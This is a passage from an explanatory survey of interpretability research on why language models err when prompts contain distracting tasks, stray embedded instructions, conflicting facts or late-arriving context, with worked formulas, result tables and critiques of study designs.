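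Another finding by Li and colleagues raises doubts about using a vector's length to measure the strength of a task. In Gemma 3, task vectors from prompts with more demonstrations were generally better at making the model do the task, but they also tended to be shorter. In some Qwen3 models, they tended to get longer. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of lexical task heads grew with more demonstrations, mostly in a Llama model. These results don't contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues measured single heads, while Li and colleagues measured the whole state at a position. Still, a shorter output doesn't necessarily have a weaker effect on the rest of the model, so researchers who report dilution in terms of length should also test what the output does.

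### What the lexical heads contribute

Lexical task heads still have causal effects of their own. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, patching these heads recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

How much a loss in these heads matters depends on the rest of the mechanism. As a simplified model, suppose that the score of the right answer depends on the target signal $L$ in the lexical heads and the target signal $F$ in the function-vector heads:

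$$\Delta s = \beta_L\,\Delta L + \beta_F\,\Delta F$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the score, and $\beta_L$ and $\beta_F$ describe how strongly the score responds to $L$ and $F$. Suppose an ambiguous demonstration lowers $L$ from 10 to 6 and leaves $F$ unchanged. The score of the right answer then falls by 3.6 if $\beta_L$ is 0.9, but by only 0.4 if $\beta_L$ is 0.1. If the right answer originally led the wrong one by 2, and the wrong answer's score stayed the same, the demonstration would cause an error in the first case but not in the second.

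The recovery rates of 10 to 90% measure what the lexical heads can do when an experimenter activates them, often more strongly than usual, in a prompt with no other task information. These rates can't simply be substituted for $\beta_L$, because in an ordinary prompt the function-vector heads might account for most of the model's performance even on a task that the lexical heads can trigger.

A more direct test would start from ambiguous product prompts that lead to answers like "America". The experimenter would reset only the lexical heads to their average outputs on the control prompts in one run, and only the function-vector heads in another. Each run would have to hold the other group at its original outputs, because resetting an early head can change the outputs of later ones. If resetting the lexical heads produced "Dodge" more often, the changes that Yang and colleagues measured probably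 contribute to the error. If resetting the function-vector heads worked better, the weak lexical signal might be mostly a side effect of a change elsewhere.

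## Prompts that contain a distracting task

In ordinary use, a competing task often comes from material around the request, such as a note left in a document, or from a pattern so common that the model continues it by default. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) uses the term "distractor task" for a competing task that leads to unwanted output. In one of its examples, from September 2024, GPT-4o was asked to write all the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13. It left out 13 but included 26. The competing task in this example is to keep counting.

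### Subtracting the competing task

Douglas and colleagues assume that a model's prediction for the next token, $p_M$, combines two others. One, $p_C$, takes the whole prompt into account, and the other, $p_L$, only continues the nearby text. They combine by multiplication:

$$p_M \propto p_C^{\,\gamma}\; p_L^{\,1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the intended task, between 0 and 1, and $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Xiong and colleagues' formula for mixed tasks adds the weighted probabilities instead, which makes a difference when the competing task puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 90% under the intended task and 1% under the competing task. With equal weights, the right answer's probability is 45.5% if the formula adds and 23% if it multiplies.

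Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which one can solve for $p_C$:

$$\log p_C = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_L) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

Neither $p_L$ nor $\gamma$ is known. To approximate $p_L$, Douglas and colleagues run the same model on a weakened prompt, from which they have removed the task description. For $\alpha$ they try fixed values, mainly 1 and 2. If $L_O$ stands for the model's scores on the original prompt and $L_W$ for those on the weakened one, the method, prior-aware decoding, chooses the next token from

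$$L = L_O + \alpha\,(L_O - L_W)$$

One of their prompts tells the model to write out the alphabet without the letter D and ends with "Output: A B C". The weakened prompt is just "Output: A B C". With invented scores, and D and E as the only options, the method works like this:

| | Score for D | Score for E | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened prompt | 7 | 3 | 2% |
| Original prompt | 6 | 4.5 | 18% |
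| Combined, $\alpha = 1$ | 5 | 6 | 73% |
| Combined, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 | 7.5 | 97% |

D scores higher than E with both prompts. But the task description lowers D's score and raises E's, and the method amplifies this change until E scores higher.

Douglas and colleagues tested this on 11 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, using four sets of tasks. Three of the sets came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse. The table gives the probability of a correct completion, in percent, without the method and with $\alpha = 2$. The averages are calculated from the results for individual models.

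| Intended task (example) | Competing task | Average of 11 models | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a text that contains an instruction | Follow that instruction | 69 → 80 | 33 → 42 | 81 → 86 |
| End an alternating sequence with anything but "B" | Continue the sequence | 8 → 23 | 4 → 47 | 29 → 24 |
| Swap the meanings of "lawful" and "unlawful" | Use the normal meanings | 57 → 73 | 57 → 84 | 51 → 79 |
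| Write the alphabet without D | Write the whole alphabet | 21 → 38 | 41 → 59 | 53 → 65 |

The method helped in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task set, with a median relative gain of 40%. The paper also reports an average gain of 30 percentage points, but the figures for individual models average only about 15.

Contrasting two outputs is not enough to produce these gains. When Douglas and colleagues kept the full prompt and subtracted the scores of a smaller model, only 10 of 16 combinations improved, and the median gain was 0.3%. So the improvement depends on what the task description contributes. In three of the four sets, that contribution was small. The researchers measured how much the prediction changed when they deleted the description, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The average change over nine models was 0.12 to 0.18 for these sets, compared with 0.78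 for the set with embedded instructions.

Such low values could result from a weak target signal, or from one of normal strength that a much stronger habit outweighs. The method uses only the model's output, so it works in both cases, and its success is little evidence of which sense of dilution applies.

### Similar problems and extra tasks

These models are old and the prompts short. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on longer prompts with a benchmark called CogLoadBench. It keeps a problem and its answer fixed and changes only how the prompt presents them. There are three kinds of problem:

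- In the context problems, the model follows a chain of five steps, such as one sediment turning into another, back to its start.
- The mathematics problems are short word problems about gaining and losing things.
- In the analogy problems, the model infers how a code changes, for example from "ho" to "!ho", and applies the same change to a new code.

The target problem appears among other problems, which act as distractors. Gupta and colleagues ran 200 problems of each kind in every condition on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B. Three of the five changes they studied add something that could compete with the target: more distractors, distractors that resemble the target, and a second task. These are the average accuracies for the last two:

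| Problems | Dissimilar distractors | Similar distractors | No second task | Remember three words | Count "the" | Multiply two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.8% | 79.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Context | 93.8% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogy | 52.3% | 21.0% | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Gupta and colleagues explain that similar distractors hurt performance in mathematics and analogy problems because they suggest a competing operation or rule. In the context problems they don't, because the names in the question identify the right chain.

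This fits the hypothesis about competing tasks, but the design allows other explanations. The similar and dissimilar distractors both use a different operation or rule from the target, but differ in subject matter. In the printed mathematics example, the target is about Julia's scones and the similar distractor is about Julia's cookies, so a model could make an error by using a number from the wrong story, even if the distractor's operation had no influence on it.

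The analogy problems have a different weakness. The printed template states that a single rule applies but doesn't mark which examples belong to the query. The model can identify the right set by its subject if the query is about cities and only one of the five sets of examples is, but not if all five are about places and four follow other rules. A model that picked a set at random would be right 20% of the time, close to the 21.0% in the table. Some of these answers may therefore be reasonable responses to an ambiguous prompt, like those to Yang and colleagues' number lists.

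In these prompts, the model is supposed to do both tasks. Most of the losses are small. Adding a multiplication of two numbers lowered the mathematics scores of four of the models by between 4.5 and 9 points but raised Llama3.1-8B's by 11.5, a gain that isn't visible in the averages.

Gupta and colleagues found larger losses with real documents. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B questions about legal contracts and scored how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer, from 0 to 100. When the prompt contained five contract passages and the models also had to answer questions about the other passages, GPT-5's score on the target question fell from 59.7 to 54.6, Claude's from 71.3 to 63.1, and Qwen3-32B's from 71.6 to 54.2. Replacing random passages with similar ones lowered GPT-5's score from 61.1 to 50.1. But similar passages may introduce competing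 answers rather than competing tasks, since the task for every passage is to find the clause that answers the question.

The researchers also trained a score on the models' activations to detect whether a prompt is the harder version of a problem. The score detected prompts with a second task almost perfectly when its training included such prompts, but did no better than chance when they were left out. The score can't identify which tasks are active, so it doesn't show whether the target task's signal weakened.

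### Stray instructions in a document

A clearer case of two tasks in one prompt is a document that contains a remark such as "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such remarks. The user gives one instruction, such as translating a text, and the text contains three harmless notes that look like instructions. To pass, a model must carry out the user's instruction, keep the format intact and ignore all three notes.

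Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse without a reasoning mode, with the pass rate falling from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. To look for a cause, Su and colleagues compared the perplexity of 131 bad responses from the largest model with that of correct ones. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The bad responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model.

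Following the notes therefore became more probable relative to ignoring them, which looks like relative dilution. However, a Qwen3 model generated the bad responses, and Gemini 3 Pro generated the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models may assign higher probability to the bad responses partly because those responses resemble their own writing style.

### Whether reasoning first helps

The losses on CogLoadBench occurred even though its prompts asked for a brief explanation before the answer. This suggests that a model may not notice it is doing the wrong task even when it reasons first.

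Longer reasoning can lower accuracy on prompts that contain distractors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make, and inserted irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of them correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the researchers let it choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer attempts. In that comparison, the model may have reasoned longer because it was already confused. Claude's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, which is better evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and it improved with a larger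 reasoning budget when the distractors were Python code.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of distraction. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the source of three of Douglas and colleagues' four sets. Su and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on prompts with stray instructions. Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, but lowered it for the other models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters. The largest models all have the mixture-of-experts design, so the researchers can't fully separate its effect from that of size.

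Distracting material can also lower the scores of models trained to reason. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such material to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with misleading material written to resemble the question.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the distracting material. In Gupta and colleagues' contract test, GPT-5 scored 40.8 with 50 passages in the prompt and 68.5 with only the relevant one. Removing the others requires knowing which passage is relevant, and a search program that selects passages automatically can leave it out.

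An explicit instruction helps most when it states a task that the rest of the prompt leaves ambiguous, as with the negation rule in Si and colleagues' experiments. Telling a model to ignore the rest of the prompt seems less effective. The mathematics and context prompts in CogLoadBench included an instruction to answer only the final question, but accuracy still fell when the prompt contained a second task.

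Yang and colleagues' results with number lists suggest that adding a demonstration that fits only the target task also helps. Gema and colleagues found that when models predicted grades from data with misleading features, longer reasoning made some of them rely more on the wrong features, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. But demonstrations that fit only the target task barely helped with the negation rule, so it is safer to combine them with an instruction.

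Prior-aware decoding suits prompts that divide cleanly into a task description and other material. It runs the model twice and needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, which many commercial services provide only in part. Setting $\alpha$ too high amplifies random errors in the scores. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a prompt like the Bluesmobile one, where the target task comes from a demonstration. The weakened prompt could be "Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", so that the method would amplify the effect of "Siri: Apple".

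Developers can also train a model to resist distraction. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples with reinforcement learning, rewarding each response in proportion to how many of the five criteria it met. The pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and the document were in the same message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Scores on two general instruction-following tests didn't fall.

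The type of training matters, as Lee and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B. These are its average scores on the 11 tests with misleading material:

| Remedy | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 25.0 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right answer | 31.5 |
| The same, with an added reward for identifying the useful information | 33.4 |

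Interventions on activations are still research tools. In earlier experiments, amplifying lexical task heads and ablating the heads involved in conflicts both corrected some errors, but both methods require finding the right heads first. Gupta and colleagues tried a more general approach, weakening the direction in a model's activations associated with harder prompts by their score. This improved answers by an average of 0.42 points out of 100 over 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of distraction.

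## Similar errors with other causes

Several of these remedies can also correct errors that don't involve a competing task. For example, deleting a distracting passage helps whether the passage suggested another task, contradicted the model's stored knowledge or made the prompt harder to process. Weak activation of the target task can also cause an error when no other task competes with it. Four other causes can produce similar wrong answers.

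### A remembered fact against a statement in the prompt

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital, the model can repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested this on the older open models Pythia and GPT-2, using 62,992 prompts that paired 248 countries and territories with the capitals of others. The models recalled the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

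Either answer could be wrong, depending on whether the user is updating an old fact or repeating a falsehood. Yu and colleagues describe the prompt as ambiguous between two tasks. But "London" and "Warsaw" both answer the question of what Poland's capital is, so a head whose output indicates the kind of answer required, such as L16 H25, could give "cities" in either case. In the Bluesmobile example, by contrast, "Dodge" and "America" answer different questions.

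To find the heads responsible, the researchers calculated how much each one raised the score of the remembered capital relative to the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, L15 H7 consistently raised this relative score and L19 H14 lowered it. When the researchers multiplied the output of L15 H7 by −0.7, the model gave the capital from the prompt in 88% of cases and the remembered one in 4%. A negative factor reverses a head's contribution, so these figures measure how well the head can control the answer, not how much it affects the answer in a normal run. Getting the model to give the remembered capital was harder.

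Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts, in prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The prompt asks for a redefinition, so "Apple" is the wrong answer. GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, usually continued with the false statement and gave the true fact in only 4.13% of 10,000 prompts. Two attention heads, L10 H7 and L11 H10, favoured the fact most. Ablating both cut the share of factual answers to 0.65%, so these heads contribute to most of the errors.

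Both heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score, and neither seems to work by recalling "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied this attention by five, the share of factual answers rose to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to about 50%.

### False statements or copying in general

Heads that lower the score of "Google" might be responding to the statement being false, or they might suppress any word that the model is about to copy from the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment, then replaced every false statement with the true one, so that the prompt named Apple as the developer of the iPhone. If the heads only suppressed falsehoods, strengthening them should not make the model's answers to these prompts worse.

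Strengthening the heads' attention made the models less accurate. When the researchers multiplied it by five, GPT-2 small gave the right answer less than 90% of the time, and when they multiplied it by ten, less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, usually continuing with "the" or "also" when it missed the answer. This supports the view that the heads suppress copying in general.

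Many of the "factual" answers may also involve little recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". At a factor of ten, the model answered 71% of these prompts correctly. It answered 23% of the others correctly, and in 45% of them it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. So stopping the model from copying one word may often let it copy another. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where the same factor raised factual answers from about 30% to 40% even when the subject didn't contain the answer.

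Campregher and colleagues also found that an attention head's role can depend on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, L24 H5 promotes the statement in the prompt when the answer is a place, and the remembered fact when the answer is a language. These effects nearly cancel out over all prompts, so the head would look unimportant on average. Averaging could also hide some heads in a search for those that support a competing task.

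Copying from the prompt can't easily explain the answer "America" for the Bluesmobile, because that word isn't in the prompt. Copying is a more plausible explanation for the errors with Jiao and colleagues' invented words, because the wrong colour appears in one of the demonstrations.

### Context that arrives too late

A model may also compute the right information too late to use it. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, give the example of someone holding a fishing rod who sees a bank. If the prompt then asks whether the bank is a financial institution, the model has to use the mention of the fishing rod to interpret "bank" before it uses "bank" to answer the question.

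Both steps take place as the model's layers process the text. If the state at "bank" doesn't represent a riverbank until layer 25, but the question's tokens read that state at layer 15, they will read the wrong meaning. The later correction can't change what they read at layer 15, because information never flows back to earlier layers. Lepori and colleagues call this explanation the race conditions hypothesis, after the engineering term for a fault that depends on the order of parallel operations.

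They tested it mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with questions about words with two meanings, renamed capitals, and the gender of people in various professions. Every question, such as whether the bank is a geographical feature, had a counterpart with the opposite answer, and the model had to get both right. Its accuracy fell greatly when they added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

The hypothesis requires a point after which new information about "bank" no longer affects the answer. The logit lens showed a clear difference between right and wrong answers from about layer 20, roughly halfway through the model. The researchers also blocked attention in groups of five layers. Accuracy rose when they blocked attention to the unrelated sentences and fell when they blocked attention to the clue about the fishing rod, but only in about the first half of the layers.

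Blocking the unrelated sentences would also help if they activated a competing task, so the main test of the hypothesis is a form of patching called backpatching. The researchers took the state at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer of the same prompt. This gave the question's tokens access to an interpretation the model had already reached, without adding information from another prompt. Accuracy rose on all three sets of questions.

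The patched state also passes through some layers a second time, and this extra processing might have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers held the patched state fixed until the layer it came from. The results were similar, which suggests the timing matters. Inserting the state from a prompt without the unrelated sentences also helped.

The size of these gains is hard to interpret, because the researchers tried many layers for each pair of questions and counted the pair as repaired if any choice worked. As a control, they made many attempts with random noise, which helped only slightly. But the noise was just 1% or 5% as large as the activation's values, and a state from a much later layer probably differs from the original activation by far more. Inserting a late state for "bank" from an unrelated prompt would be a stricter control.

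Timing doesn't seem to explain every failure either. The researchers had the model describe the meaning of "bank" from its states at different layers. Unrelated sentences delayed the right meaning, as the hypothesis predicts, but in some failed cases it never appeared. Backpatching can't correct those cases, because there is no late state with the right meaning to move to an earlier layer.

The experiments cover word meanings and facts about people and places, not the choice of task. The same problem could arise with tasks if the model worked out too late that "Siri: Apple" shows a product and its maker. One could test this by copying the state at "Apple" from a late layer of the failed Bluesmobile run into an earlier layer. If the answer changed to "Dodge", the model had the necessary information but couldn't use it in time.

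### The right task, carried out badly

A model that recognises the task can still get the answer wrong. Wang and Li (2026) distinguish this error from a failure to recognise the task in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*. They test models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, which process both images and text. Each image shows several objects, and the model has to name the odd one out by either colour or shape. Only the demonstrations show which feature matters.

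If the demonstrations ask for the odd colour, gray, and the model answers "star", it has named a shape instead, which Wang and Li call false task recognition. If the demonstrations ask for the odd shape, a star, and the model answers "square", they count this as correct task recognition with a false answer, because the model named a shape but chose the wrong object. Both errors were more common when the objects appeared in images than when the prompt described them in words. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4% with text and 63.6% with images.

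False task recognition may itself be a case of task competition, since naming the colour and naming the shape are both plausible tasks. The alternative explanation is the second kind of error, in which the model does the right task but gets the wrong answer. If the task is to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, "Ford" would be an error of this kind because it is the wrong car maker, whereas "America" suggests that the model did another task.

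Wang and Li classified the errors only by checking whether the answer was a colour or a shape. This can't show whether a model that answered "star" had failed to infer the task from the demonstrations, or had inferred it but not applied it to the new image. They therefore also measured attention inside the models. In the middle layers, the label of each demonstration attended strongly to the object it described, even when the final answer was wrong. The last token of the prompt attended to the labels and these objects only in later layers, after the link between label and object had weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models construct the task but don't reliably transfer it to the new image.

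The attention patterns are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. If the label "gray" attends to a gray object, the model has matched a word to part of an image, which it could do without inferring that every answer should be a colour. A probe or a function vector for "name the odd colour" would be more direct evidence that the model represented the task.

When the researchers made the attention uniform over the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% on what appears to be a different set of images. Gemma-3-27B's fell from 78.6% to zero. A model that had only lost the ability to keep track of the task would still name the right feature some of the time, so the score of zero suggests that the intervention damaged much more than that ability.

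They tried to fix the errors by making the last token attend more to the objects that the labels had picked out in the middle layers. Averaged over three runs, this raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point across four models and four sets of questions. If poor transfer caused most of the errors, a fix aimed at it should have corrected more of them, but this one may have strengthened the wrong part of the signal.

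### Parts of a question that interfere

Some questions require two pieces of information that can interfere with each other. To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to identify George Orwell and then recall when he was born. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict errors on such questions from the model's activations for the two parts, without running it on the combined question.

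Their explanation relies on superposition, which here means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, not that it mixes tasks as described earlier. The directions of some features must therefore overlap. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, and a later layer measures the first by how far the activation extends in its direction. If only the first feature is active, the reading is 1. If the second is also active, the reading rises to 1.5, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. At 120 degrees, it would fall to 0.5. An ideal decoder could correct for the overlap, but Lu and colleagues assume that a real model does so imperfectly.

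They measure the overlap with a score called compositional interference:

$$\text{CI} = \max_i \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the vectors for the parts of the question. With two parts, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is zero for perpendicular vectors and 0.25 for an angle of either 60 or 120 degrees. The score therefore doesn't show whether one part would strengthen or weaken the reading of the other, so a high value isn't evidence of dilution.

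To get the vectors, the researchers ran the model on each part separately and took the state at the last token. Prompts of the same type have similar states whatever they ask about, so the researchers subtracted the average state for each group of similar prompts. This step is essential, because without it higher scores went with slightly fewer errors.

They tested the score on Llama-3.2-3B, using only questions for which the model had answered both parts correctly. The model still got 78.4% of the combined questions wrong. The researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the score ranked wrong answers ahead of right ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets the error rate, which was 0.784 here. The interference score got 0.873.

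The prediction is much less reliable for a single question. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.210, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The correlation was over 0.85 in size when the researchers averaged over groups of questions with similar scores, but averaging hides the differences within each group. The score is therefore better suited to choosing a set of difficult questions than to explaining a particular error. The score also predicted errors in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in Llama-3.2-3B when it was tested on recalling facts in ten languages other than English.

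Something other than interference could make the same questions difficult. Lu and colleagues examined this in small models they trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". Neither the length of the commands nor how often their parts occurred in training explained the results. In one test, they compared 75 models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each model's own scores predicted its errors only slightly better than the other models' scores did. At least on this task, the score seems to reflect mostly what makes a command hard for all the models.

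The researchers did not test whether changing the angle between two vectors improved the answer, so the evidence that interference causes the errors is only correlational. Such an intervention would also help distinguish interference from task competition. If a competing task caused the error, removing its signal should correct the answer. But the question about Orwell needs both parts, so removing either one should make the answer worse.

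### Telling the causes apart

The wrong answer can suggest the cause of an error, as "America" and "Ford" do for the Bluesmobile, but it doesn't establish it. An intervention is more informative if it changes only one part of the failed run, because replacing the whole internal state could repair almost any of these errors.

The table lists how each explanation predicts a failed prompt will differ from a similar one that works. These predictions follow from the proposed mechanisms, and none of the experiments above tests all five on the same prompts. An error can also have more than one cause. For example, if a prompt renames a capital, the new name conflicts with a fact the model remembers, and the model may also process the new name too late.

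| Cause | What should be visible inside the model | What should repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competing task | A second task is active, and the target task's signal is weaker in absolute size or relative to it | Removing the second task's signal without directly changing the target's |
| Remembered fact against the prompt | The signal for the kind of answer is normal, but different heads favour different answers of that kind | Weakening the heads that favour the unwanted answer, or strengthening those that oppose it |
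| Context that arrives too late | The right information appears, but only after the tokens that need it have read an earlier state | Moving the late state to an earlier layer of the same run |
| Right task, carried out badly | The target task's signal is normal and no other task is strongly active, but the signal for the right answer is weak | Supplying the missing fact or directing attention to the right part of the query, while leaving the task signal alone |
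| Interference between parts of a question | Both parts are active, and their directions overlap | Reducing the overlap while keeping both parts |
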